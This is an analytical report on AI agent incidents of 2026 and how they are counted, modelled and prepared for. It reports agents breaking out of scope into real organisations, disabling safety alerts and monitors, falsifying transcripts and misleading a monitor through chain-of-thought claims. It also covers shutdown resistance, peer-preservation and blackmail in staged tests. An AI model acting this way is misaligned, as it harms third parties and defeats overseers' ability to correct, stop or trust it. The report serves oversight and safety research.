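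AISI's results support the same conclusion. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. The comparison between models is imperfect because later agents reused what earlier ones had left on GitHub, and weaker models may have lacked the skill to get as far. Faulty prompts had also led some agents to believe that they had no permitted way to finish. But AISI found that agents went out of scope even in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompts cannot fully explain the behaviour.

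For Opus 4.7, the misleading set-up seems to have mattered more. The model identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target because it had the right name and was reachable. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Attacking without checking was still reckless, but a prompt that listed the permitted targets might well have prevented the break-in.

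Developers also bear some responsibility for a model's conduct, since they trained it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, and the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure and stopping. Anthropic had weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the second version, trained without them, much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still has not found a single root cause.

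Biased reasoning also weakens the monitoring meant to catch a model when its sandbox fails. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the PyPI attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. When staff removed the chain of thought and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

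## Counting incidents: registers, audits and what reports leave out

One published count of AI agents' misconduct lists 22 incidents since January 2025, and another lists more than 1,600 in 2026 alone. Both can be right because their sources and definitions of an incident differ. Some counts start from developers' disclosures, and others from news reports or users' screenshots.

### Counts drawn from developers and the press

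*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the 44 cases METR collected for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. A case qualifies only if an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, outside any test designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR took 18 cases from its own tests of what models can do and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR chose its 18 from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, keeping those that looked most interesting after a quick review.

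Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Google and Meta also took part in the report, but none of the public cases came from their documents. Anthropic may just have published more detail, so these counts don't show how often each company's models misbehave.

METR scored each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception. It found both in 25 cases, and in five cases the agent had taken steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion quickly became outdated when OpenAI's agents switched off safety alerts and removed a monitor in October. Also, Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the finer-grained scores, and it was the agent responsible in seven of the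 cases.

The catalogue may omit much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR called on developers to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers apparently successful runs on its longest tasks, and secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* puts the share that involved cheating at 16%. A rate is more useful than a list, but this one is a share of apparent successes, not of all runs. If one model cheats in 16 of 100 apparent successes and its successor cheats in 16 of 200, the rate falls to 8% although the amount of cheating is the same.

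The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, argue that this reliance favours events that are novel, emotional or easy to measure, such as deaths, over technical failures that harm nobody. They found that the database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents in their study. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the database's reports into categories. This makes trends easier to see, but it can't add incidents that journalists didn't cover.

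The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that also works from news articles. Software labels an event an "incident" if an AI system has already done harm, and writes a reason for the label. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers more than 300 reported incidents in July, but the monitor logged them as one incident. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers an earlier study of nearly 700 cases, which the monitor also logged as one incident. The number of entries is therefore a count of news stories. The software's reasons also need checking. For the July surge, it cites "injury to persons via cyberattacks", which its own summary of the news doesn't mention.

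### The study behind the reported surge

The July figure, which The Guardian reported on 29 August, comes from the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the project with money from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Observatory searches X for posts in which users share conversations with AI systems, usually as screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe how it worked between October 2025 and March 2026.

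| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| A cheap language model removes posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 scores the evidence from 0 to 9, and posts with 5 or more stay in | 895 posts |
| Software and reviewers merge posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

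A score of 5 means the post contains clear evidence of an AI system acting against its user's wishes or hiding something, and an ordinary mistake is the less likely explanation. The behaviour can be minor and the evidence partial. Almost three-quarters of the incidents, 516, scored 5, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent had offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post shaming the volunteer who rejected it. In other incidents, an agent deleted hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop, and a model twice claimed to have saved files that it hadn't. Few of the incidents would count as a loss of control under any of the stricter definitions.

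The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. More discussion of misbehaving AI therefore doesn't fully explain the increase. But neither comparison accounts for how much people used agents, and companies released several new agent products during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to misbehave could explain the rise.

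The scoring is another weak point. Two human reviewers scored 52 posts, and Claude agreed with their consensus slightly better than they had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). That is a good result for a small test, but real incidents are very rare among the posts. If Claude wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in 400, it would let in about 460 of the 183,420 posts, equal to about half of the 895 it accepted. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low.

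The summer surge also looks less dramatic beside earlier figures. July's total of more than 300 was nearly double June's, which implies about 150 or slightly more in June. But the same project had counted 319 in the month to 12 March. Unless the Observatory changed its method, the count had roughly halved by June and returned to about its March level in July. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,600 for the year so far, but a cumulative total doesn't show whether the monthly count is rising or falling.

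The count is probably too low for other reasons. Companies rarely let staff post screenshots of internal work, and many users wouldn't recognise misconduct if they saw it. The break-ins during developers' tests could not have entered the count this way until someone disclosed them.

### Other traces, and a scale instead of a count

Screenshots are one of the public traces an agent can leave. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise* and listed 12 such traces. They rate users' transcripts highly for both feasibility and value, but Shaffer Shane advised on the paper, so this is not an independent endorsement of his method. Detecting an agent copying itself across cloud machines would be just as valuable, but outsiders are unlikely to see it without a regulator's powers. Round-the-clock activity is a poor sign of an agent because it is easy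 to imitate.

Bollinger and colleagues have most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, since an agent using such a model must send every step of its reasoning through them. They say outsiders could do this without special access, but also that the cloud companies are the ones who can see the traffic. They accept that open sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Transluce's discovery of the attempts on the Canadian archive supports their hopes, but it also supports their caution, because Transluce found the traces months later and could not confidently say whose agents had left them.

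The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, grades the situation instead of counting events. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five levels. At Level 0 there are no warning signs, and at Level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AI Security Institute cases at Level 2. A grade is less sensitive to publicity than a count, because ten more reports of the same event would not change it. But deciding when incidents are no longer "isolated" still requires knowing how common they are.

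### Bouke's audit of 22 incidents

Bouke applied a stricter rule than the registers. He included events between January 2025 and 26 September 2026 only if an agent using tools had caused or attempted something outside its permitted scope and the developer, the tester or a public body had published its own account. Twenty-two incidents qualified. Only one happened in ordinary use, when the Replit agent deleted a user's live database. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or test environments that reached public services.

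| Question | What the 22 accounts describe |
|---|---|
| Was there an effect outside the permitted scope? | Yes in 20; the other two were designed experiments |
| Could the agent have completed the task by permitted means? | No in 6; unknown in 9; the other 7 were feasible, mixed or did not fit the question |
| Did the agent stop? | It continued in 13; 5 accounts are silent; 4 describe some form of stopping or calling for help |
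| What let the action succeed? | Open network access in 19, alone or with another fault |

The four cases in the third row differ. Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its break-ins once it recognised a real target. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but only after breaking in. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up seven more times after its command to abort failed. The fourth case was a staged test in which Claude 4 contacted regulators and the media without permission, so Bouke counts its call for help as an out-of-scope action.

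The audit's total depends heavily on what counts as one incident. METR's 44 cases share a single row, as do Google's three break-ins and the roughly 700 attackers in the Hugging Face intrusion, but Anthropic's first three cases have a row each. Listing METR's cases separately would triple the total to 65.

Bouke is the paper's only author, and one person did the first round of coding. A second coder then answered three of the questions without seeing the first answers. The two coders agreed in 86% of cases on whether several agents were involved, 77% on stopping, and only 55% on whether the task was possible. Most disagreements about whether the task was possible arose because one coder inferred an answer where the other chose "unknown", so the count of six impossible tasks is the least reliable of the main results. The count of 19 cases with open network access is more reliable as a description,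 but a developer cannot use it to judge how dangerous open access is without knowing how many agents had open access and did nothing wrong.

The 20 cases with an outside effect are also what one would expect from a search of published incidents, because a developer is much more likely to write about an agent that escaped its sandbox than about one that the sandbox stopped. Bouke points out that such accounts seldom include the number of attempts before the successful one. In one laboratory study he cites, agents tried a prohibited action in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another, 23 of 25 runs (92%) included an attempt, but only three (12%) succeeded. In a register that counted only successes, the first group would look much worse, although the second group tried more often.

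### How the risk builds up over many attempts

Bouke's formula *e* = *a* × *b* gives the chance of an escape (a successful out-of-scope action) at a single attempt. His full model follows an agent over repeated attempts. At each one, the agent may escape (*e*), complete the task by permitted means (*s*), stop safely (*g*) or carry on. If these chances stay constant and nobody interrupts the run, the chance of an escape within *K* attempts is

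$$F(K) = \frac{e}{e+s+g}\left[1-(1-e-s-g)^K\right]$$

The bracket is the chance that the run has ended by then, and the fraction is the share of endings that are escapes.

Suppose an agent never gives up and has ten attempts, each with a 1% chance of completion and a 1% chance of escape. The chance that it neither completes the task nor escapes is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. Escapes make up half of the remaining 18.3%, or 9.1% (Bouke prints 9.2%). If both chances are 10% per attempt, the chance of neither outcome is only 10.7%, and the chance of escape is 44.6%.

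With no limit on attempts, both agents would escape in half of their runs. A test that cuts agents off after ten attempts would make the first agent look about five times safer, only because it takes longer to escape. Bouke also reviewed 102 published evaluations of agents, and 79 of them did not distinguish running out of attempts from failing the task. Only 20 recorded both safe stopping and rule-breaking as separate outcomes, and none published everything needed to estimate the full model.

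In this model, impossible tasks are so risky because the agent can keep trying until it escapes. With a 1% chance of escape per attempt, an agent that never stops has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 attempts and is certain to escape eventually. If it also has a 9% chance of stopping at each attempt, only one run in ten ends in escape. In *ImpossibleBench*, a test by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, letting GPT-5 refer a contradictory task to a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Bouke cautions that the option may have made GPT-5 stop more often, try to cheat less often, or both.

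Running many agents has a similar effect. If each of *N* independent agents has a chance *F* of escaping, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-F)^N$$

If each agent independently has the 9.1% chance of escape from the first example, ten agents have a 62% chance of at least one escape and 50 agents have a 99% chance, even though no individual agent is more dangerous. But agents in the same environment may not be independent. They might all meet the same open connection, or share their discoveries as OpenAI's agents did. For ten agents, the chance of at least one escape could then be anywhere between 9% and 91%, even if each agent's own chance is still 9.1%. Sharing could also raise each agent's own chance, which would raise the overall chance further.

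### What a rising count can mean

An incident enters a register only if somebody detects it and somebody publishes it. The example below uses invented figures: 10,000 runs, a 1% chance of an incident in each, a 40% chance that an incident is detected and a 50% chance that a detected incident is published.

| What changes | Runs | Incidents | Detected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
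| Developers run twice as many agents | 20,000 | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| Each agent is twice as likely to cause an incident | 10,000 | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| Monitoring catches twice as many | 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Developers publish everything they detect | 10,000 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

The published count doubles in every row, but the agents behave worse only in the third. In the last two rows, nothing has got worse and the developers deserve some credit.

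All of these changes may have contributed to the rise in 2026, but better detection and more candour clearly did. The incidents Bouke lists mostly happened between April and July and were mostly disclosed between July and September. Anthropic's first four cases became public only because the company searched for incidents after OpenAI's disclosure, and one of them dated from January.

Developers would have to publish the number of runs for each model and type of environment, ideally with the number of attempts in each, to separate the explanations. They could estimate their detection rate by planting known examples of misconduct among ordinary records and checking how many their monitors find. Measuring candour would require the total number of incidents they detected, including the ones they chose not to describe. An outside body could hold that total if developers don't want to publish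 it.

Incident rates are also comparable only when they count similar events in similar tests. Anthropic's first search found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about four in 100,000. The AI Security Institute found out-of-scope actions in ten of 122 runs, or about eight in 100. The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first, but the institute counted any out-of-scope action and had deliberately given its agents internet access for a difficult hacking task. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, across a much broader set of tests.

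Running successive models through the same test avoids most of these problems, though it doesn't measure how often incidents happen in ordinary use. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer models were much less likely than Mythos 5 to take a severely harmful action. On that measure, Anthropic's models improved while the number of published incidents rose.

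## Hypothetical cases: staged tests, scenarios and hazard analysis

Registers include only events that have already happened. To study events that haven't, researchers stage situations that could lead a model to misbehave and observe what it does, write scenarios of worse events, or look for weak points in a laboratory's organisation before anything goes wrong. They can now check this work against the incidents of 2026.

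### Will a model let itself be shut down?

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, ran the best-known shutdown test. As Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Palisade gave 13 models a series of maths problems, which the models had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

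Palisade had not told the models in those runs to allow the shutdown. When it added that instruction, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%.

The main objection is that the models had conflicting instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro with stricter scoring, which counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. Each row below covers 1,000 runs.

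| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the maths, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after submitting the answers | 100% |

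OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. Google DeepMind concluded that the models had been trying to finish their task, not to survive. In its reasoning, Gemini often treated the shutdown message as part of the puzzle. But zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in Google DeepMind's set-up, so compliance depended heavily on the exact wording.

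A commenter on the post replied that an instruction can fix one case without removing the reasoning that led to it. Shutdown prevents an agent from finishing almost any task, and no prompt can list every harmful thing that might help it finish. One of the researchers answered that the test showed only a narrow form of this reasoning, tied to the task in hand, and was not evidence of a general drive to survive. The researcher is probably right about the evidence, but the commenter's point matters more to whoever has to stop an agent, because an agent that blocks its shutdown to finish some maths is no easier to stop than one with a general drive to survive.

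Thorstad adds that resistance in this test would not have harmed anyone, and that the evidence comes from a single study of a single task. He also suggests that the news of a replacement gave the models a reason to comply, whereas Google DeepMind meant it as the strongest possible threat. The models' full compliance is consistent with both interpretations.

Later tests have gone beyond maths problems. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade tested a robot in December 2025 and saw some resistance, but gives no rate. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes models that protected other models from shutdown by inflating the other models' scores or tampering with the shutdown mechanism, often without an explicit incentive. If those results hold up, they would be hard to explain as a conflict between shutdown and the model's own task.

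### Blackmail and whistleblowing

In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 4 read a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. According to Thorstad, it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic and several academic partners then ran tests of this kind on 16 models from various developers. According to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, each model had a mission, faced an immediate threat to it, and could remove the threat by blackmailing a colleague. All 16 used blackmail, many of them consistently.

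The result is good evidence that these models can produce blackmail under pressure, but little evidence of how often they would do so in an ordinary office. The researchers designed the prompts to leave the models few other options. The affair serves only as leverage in the story, and a capable model may recognise this. But safety testers look for rare failures on purpose, and ordinary work can also leave an agent few options by accident, as broken tasks did in 2026.

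None of the 2026 incidents described earlier involved blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The closest cases were the blog post shaming a matplotlib volunteer and the false identities that an agent used to press a software maintainer. In both, the agent was trying to get its code accepted, not to keep itself running.

Whistleblowing tests have a different problem, because people disagree about the right answer. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude 4 contacted regulators and the media without permission. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI also tested whether models would secretly report crimes to the authorities, but didn't specify what the models should do. The 2026 paper's own tests check for the opposite fault, in which an agent covers up fraud or violence for its company. A model could fail one test by reporting a crime and the other by keeping quiet,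 so a whistleblowing rate means little unless the tester states beforehand what the model may do.

During the July intrusion, none of the agents in the transcripts reported another agent to their own developer.

### How a test becomes an event in the press

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers planned to replace it. "This has already happened," he said. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) objects that the test's transcripts show a person had told the chatbot to care about its goal. Hinton was describing a real test result, but he left out that instruction, so it sounds as if the chatbot acted entirely on its own.

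*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) gives more context. Its subheading places the events "in recent simulations" but says that AI systems "blackmailed their human users", although the people they threatened were fictional. Policy papers can also omit the test conditions. Gruetzemacher opens by citing shutdown resistance as a reason for urgent planning, without mentioning how much it fell when the instructions were clearer.

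*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that human-like wording made little or no difference to readers' views of AI, although critics often blame it for misunderstandings. Most of the 815 participants, all in the United States, read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or neutral wording. Before and afterwards, they answered questions about matters such as human control over AI. A separate group of 97 read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially.

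Replacing "the model wanted" with a neutral phrase may therefore do little for readers if the danger still sounds real. Hou and colleagues did not test whether clearly labelling a test as a test helps, and one reading session can't measure the effect of years of headlines. But a reporter can prevent the most basic mistake by naming the tester and the invented parts in the same sentence as the behaviour. A report could say, "In an office simulated by Anthropic, a model threatened to expose a fictional supervisor's affair after reading that the supervisor would shut it down." The next sentence should give the model's instructions and the number of runs.

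Claims about motive need the same care. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) sets a good example by describing a model's choice to keep running as "self-preservation-like" within the test and stating that the choice does not demonstrate a motive or an intention.

### Do staged tests predict anything?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to predict serious failures from smaller tests. They used 29 tasks to rate 13 models on misaligned motive (*M*), harm-enabling capability (*C*) and ability to evade monitoring (*E*), and multiplied the ratings:

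$$\text{score} = M \times C \times E$$

A model rated 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 would score 0.2. If its developer halved any one rating, the score would fall to 0.1, and if any rating were zero, the score would be zero. The scoring reflects the idea that loss of control requires all three together.

Huang and colleagues then ran the models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved a harmful aim and a monitor missed it. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation is strong, but with only 13 models, five of them versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. For individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, which means the scores accounted for about a third of the variation. The researchers also built the simulated cases from the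 same kinds of behaviour they had used for the score. Their results show that some staged tests predict the results of others, but they have not yet shown that any staged test predicts a real incident.

The 2026 incidents support one explanation from the shutdown tests, that models go around limits to finish a task. They give less support to the idea of a survival drive, since some of the agents in the July intrusion accepted a high risk of failure so that others could learn from it. Unclear instructions cannot explain everything either. Some of those agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their permission and attacked it anyway. In the British test, Anthropic later found that telling Mythos 5 it was on the wrong path was not enough to stop it.

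### Scenarios of worse events

Written scenarios cover events too dangerous to stage. Four of the 12 concrete scenarios collected by Stix and colleagues end in human extinction. Two involve engineered pandemics, two involve failures of critical infrastructure, and the others involve war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The estimated costs range from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

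Even the least damaging scenario involves about 20 times the $1.4 billion in damage at which Stix and colleagues start using the term "loss of control". Nothing in the published accounts of the 2026 incidents suggests damage on that scale. The scenarios were therefore poor preparation for the first incidents, which were small break-ins by agents that their developers could still switch off.

Their practical advice was more useful. They recommend examining where a developer uses a system, what that environment lets the system do and what the system has permission to do. Before giving a system a new tool, the developer should consider every action the tool makes possible. Such a review of OpenAI's package store might have found both the message board and the route to the internet, without anyone having to predict the agents' goals.

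Gruetzemacher divides preparation into response and resilience. Response begins with containment, which means cutting a system off from what it needs, such as data centres, networks or power. Responders must then neutralise the threat so it does not return when they restore services. Resilience is work done in advance. Some of it keeps recovery possible, for example by giving people a physical switch, which software cannot override, for shutting down power plants. The rest, such as securing food and medicine supplies, makes an emergency shutdown less deadly.

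The right response also depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. Accidental cases, such as many systems reacting to one another too quickly, need circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset easily, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. In adversarial cases, a system is working against its operators, so officials should escalate in steps and keep each measure in place until they have verified that lifting it is safe.

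| Severity | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: a single data centre at most | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| Class 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power |
| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

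The July intrusion required little more than Class 0 measures, but it does not fit neatly into either column. There is no evidence that the agents set out to escape human control in general, yet they worked around each obstacle as an adversary would. The case supports Gruetzemacher's warning about restoring services too early, since the agents were back on the internet about two days after OpenAI rebuilt the package store.

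The framework does not cover detection or the verification of alerts. Gruetzemacher notes in a footnote that these steps may often be easier for catastrophic events than for lesser ones. That may be true of a national blackout, but the most damaging mistakes in 2026 came at these steps, when staff saw an alert and misjudged what it meant.

### Looking for hazards in a laboratory

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined how an AI laboratory is organised rather than an AI model. They used company documents and current law to describe a generic developer that uses AI agents to write its own code. They avoided methods that trace every accident to a broken part, because accidents can also happen when each part works. For example, a monitor may raise a correct alert just after a careful reviewer has approved the code.

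Carlucci and colleagues ran three methods in parallel. One of them, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), lists who controls what, by which action, and how they learn the result. The list has 21 entries, with blanks wherever the public documents lacked the information. The documents describe monitors and access controls in detail but are vague about who is in charge. They name no one responsible for pausing or restricting a model already in use, although a senior safety officer can approve a model's temporary use before a full audit. They also name no one responsible for sending incident reports to California's regulator, which are due within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Employees can report worrying behaviour, but the documents describe no way for them to hear what happened next. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have filled these gaps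 privately.

The second method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, and which conditions could lead to them.
2. Draw the chain of control, including the information that flows back up it.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe: if nobody takes it, if someone takes it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early or late, or if it lasts too long or not long enough.
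4. Trace what could cause each of these failures.

For example, safety staff might stop a dangerous agent too late. The alert may have been stuck in a queue, the approval procedure may have been slow, or each team may have thought another was handling it. A better monitor would not solve the last two problems. OpenAI's slow response to the 19 July alert fits this analysis. The 27 June alert fits another cause on the list, in which staff correctly identify the behaviour but do not consider it a threat.

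The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how safeguards can decline through ordinary use. Carlucci and colleagues found four such patterns. Exceptions to the rules pile up while busy staff turn down noisy alerts. Monitors remain tuned to the old model after a new one arrives. Reviewers gradually start judging the agent's new code by the standard of its earlier code. They also read the agent's explanation alongside its work, and check whether the two agree instead of judging the work independently. Anthropic's experience with the PyPI attack supports this last concern, although the reviewer in that case was an AI monitor. It flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when it could not.

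This method assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, but the agents that falsified their transcripts in July clearly were. The study also relies on documents about how work should happen rather than observing the work itself. More importantly for incident reporting, Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their system around the developer. Their six losses are the developer's own, such as its reputation and revenue. None of the 21 entries covers telling another organisation that an agent has reached its systems, which several developers had to do in 2026.

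### An invented case: files on an unknown server

A developer can practise that decision in a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a pretend emergency as new facts arrive. In one invented case, an agent is tidying a developer's code when, at 08:20, it starts copying files to a server that nobody at the company recognises. It finishes at 09:00. The monitor reads only completed sessions, so nobody sees the alert until 09:30. Carlucci and colleagues cite the same half-hour delay from OpenAI's published account of its monitoring. If the agent had been working on a day-long task, the alert might not have come until the evening.

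| Deadline | What staff know | What they must decide | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Files have left the company; nobody knows why | How much to stop, and which records to save | Security staff, the person who can pause the model, the server's hosting company |
| First day | The files include a customer's records; the server belongs to a small design firm | Whether to pause the model elsewhere, and whether the law requires a report | The customer, the design firm and, if required, the regulator |
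| First week | The agent used a password that the firm had accidentally published | What to publish, and who should investigate | The public, outside investigators, other developers with a similar set-up |

In the first hour, staff may not know whether the server is a forgotten backup, belongs to a criminal who has hijacked the agent, or is a place the agent found for itself. In each case, they should stop the agent and anything it has started, cancel its credentials, block the server and save the logs. If other agents can read the company's chat system, staff should use the telephone instead. Under OpenAI's new rule, they would also have to pause the activity by 10:00 unless they could rule out a real problem, so somebody on duty would need the authority to pause it.

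The developer can't notify outsiders about every alert. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents produced about 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months, or six to seven a day. A sensible trigger for notification is confirmation that data has left the company or that an agent has entered someone else's system. This case meets both conditions on the first day.

The customer needs to know which records are gone and when they left, so that it can protect the people in them. It does not need an explanation of the agent's motives, and the developer should say that it does not have one yet. The design firm looks like a suspect at first but turns out to be a victim, so the developer should use the first call to ask for help without accusing anyone. The customer will want the files deleted immediately, but the developer should first ask the hosting company to preserve a sealed copy of the evidence.

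By Friday the developer can publish the dates, the type of data and the steps it has taken. It should not give a cause yet, or it may have to withdraw the explanation later, as Anthropic did. Staff search the agent's earlier sessions and, the following Monday, find another transfer, made in March to a different server. The developer now has to correct its statement and call a company that does not know an agent was on its server.

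## What incidents do to an organisation's reputation

When a developer tells a company about an intrusion that nobody there has noticed, it reveals information that could damage its own reputation. Research on other kinds of crisis gives some idea of what the developer could lose, but very little of it concerns AI companies, and many of the experiments asked students to judge invented people or firms.

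### How people assign blame

Timothy Coombs, a communication researcher, developed a widely used theory of how crises harm reputations. It starts from the idea that people look for the cause of a bad event, and get angry with an organisation if they think it could have prevented it. Coombs groups crises by how much blame they usually attract:

- A misfortune, such as a natural disaster or a false rumour, attracts little blame, because the organisation looks like a victim.
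- An accident, such as an equipment failure, attracts some blame.
- A preventable fault, such as a human error or deliberate misconduct, attracts the most.

The public can blame an organisation more for a crisis if it has had similar ones before or has treated people badly. The public then judges a misfortune as harshly as it would normally judge an accident, and an accident as harshly as a preventable fault.

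Coombs advises organisations to warn and help those at risk before considering their own image, and then to accept more responsibility the more blame they face. In his experiments, a full apology for an accident protected a company's reputation no better than an excuse accompanied by useful information. An excessive response can make people think the crisis is worse than it looks.

The theory helps to explain why OpenAI's August report was more damaging than its July statement. The July statement described a "highly isolated" test, so readers could easily see the intrusion as an accident. The August report disclosed that staff had let a run continue after an alert on 27 June, which made the intrusion look preventable.

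The categories are harder to apply to a model's behaviour. Coombs treats a technical failure as an accident and a human error as preventable, but a model's tendency to break out of a sandbox is a technical failure that results from people's decisions about training. Anthropic first attributed its three break-ins to a misunderstanding with a contractor, which is a human error and so arguably the more blameworthy kind of cause under this theory. The theory also predicts that the public will judge each new incident at OpenAI or Anthropic more harshly than the last, even if it does less harm.

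### Breaking the news oneself

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before anyone else can. Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the Blow*, showed 65 Dutch students a news story about an invented drug company whose cholesterol pill caused headaches. In one version the company announced the problem itself, and in the other an outside agency exposed it. The students could then order a free health-check CD-ROM from the same company, and 59% of those who read that the company had come forward did so, compared with 13% of the others.

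The gap is large, but because the experiment was small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 65 percentage points. Ordering a free disc also takes much less trust than buying a drug.

Two further experiments, with 71 and 74 students, also varied the company's past record. In one, a chemical company had spilled waste into the Rhine. If it had a poor record, students rated its trustworthiness at 2.83 out of 5 when it came forward and 2.31 when an environmental group exposed it. If it had a good record, the ratings were almost identical (2.77 and 2.78). The other experiment, about an insurer that had rejected valid claims, produced a similar pattern. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that people don't expect candour from a company they distrust, so it impresses them more.

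Larger samples show a smaller benefit. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) combined six experiments with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. The students read about a politician who had accepted a forbidden donation or a doctor who had neglected a patient. Confessing before someone else revealed the fault improved ratings of trustworthiness (*r* = 0.13), credibility (0.09) and expertise (0.08). These effects are small on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a perfect relationship.

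The content of the confession also mattered. In the main experiment, the politician scored 3.76 out of 9 for trustworthiness when a committee exposed him, 4.75 when he confessed, and about 5.7 when he also explained either why he was confessing or how he had found the mistake. The paper gives the pooled effect of these explanations as another 0.13, but its test statistic is only about half as large as the one for confessing, so about 0.07 seems more likely.

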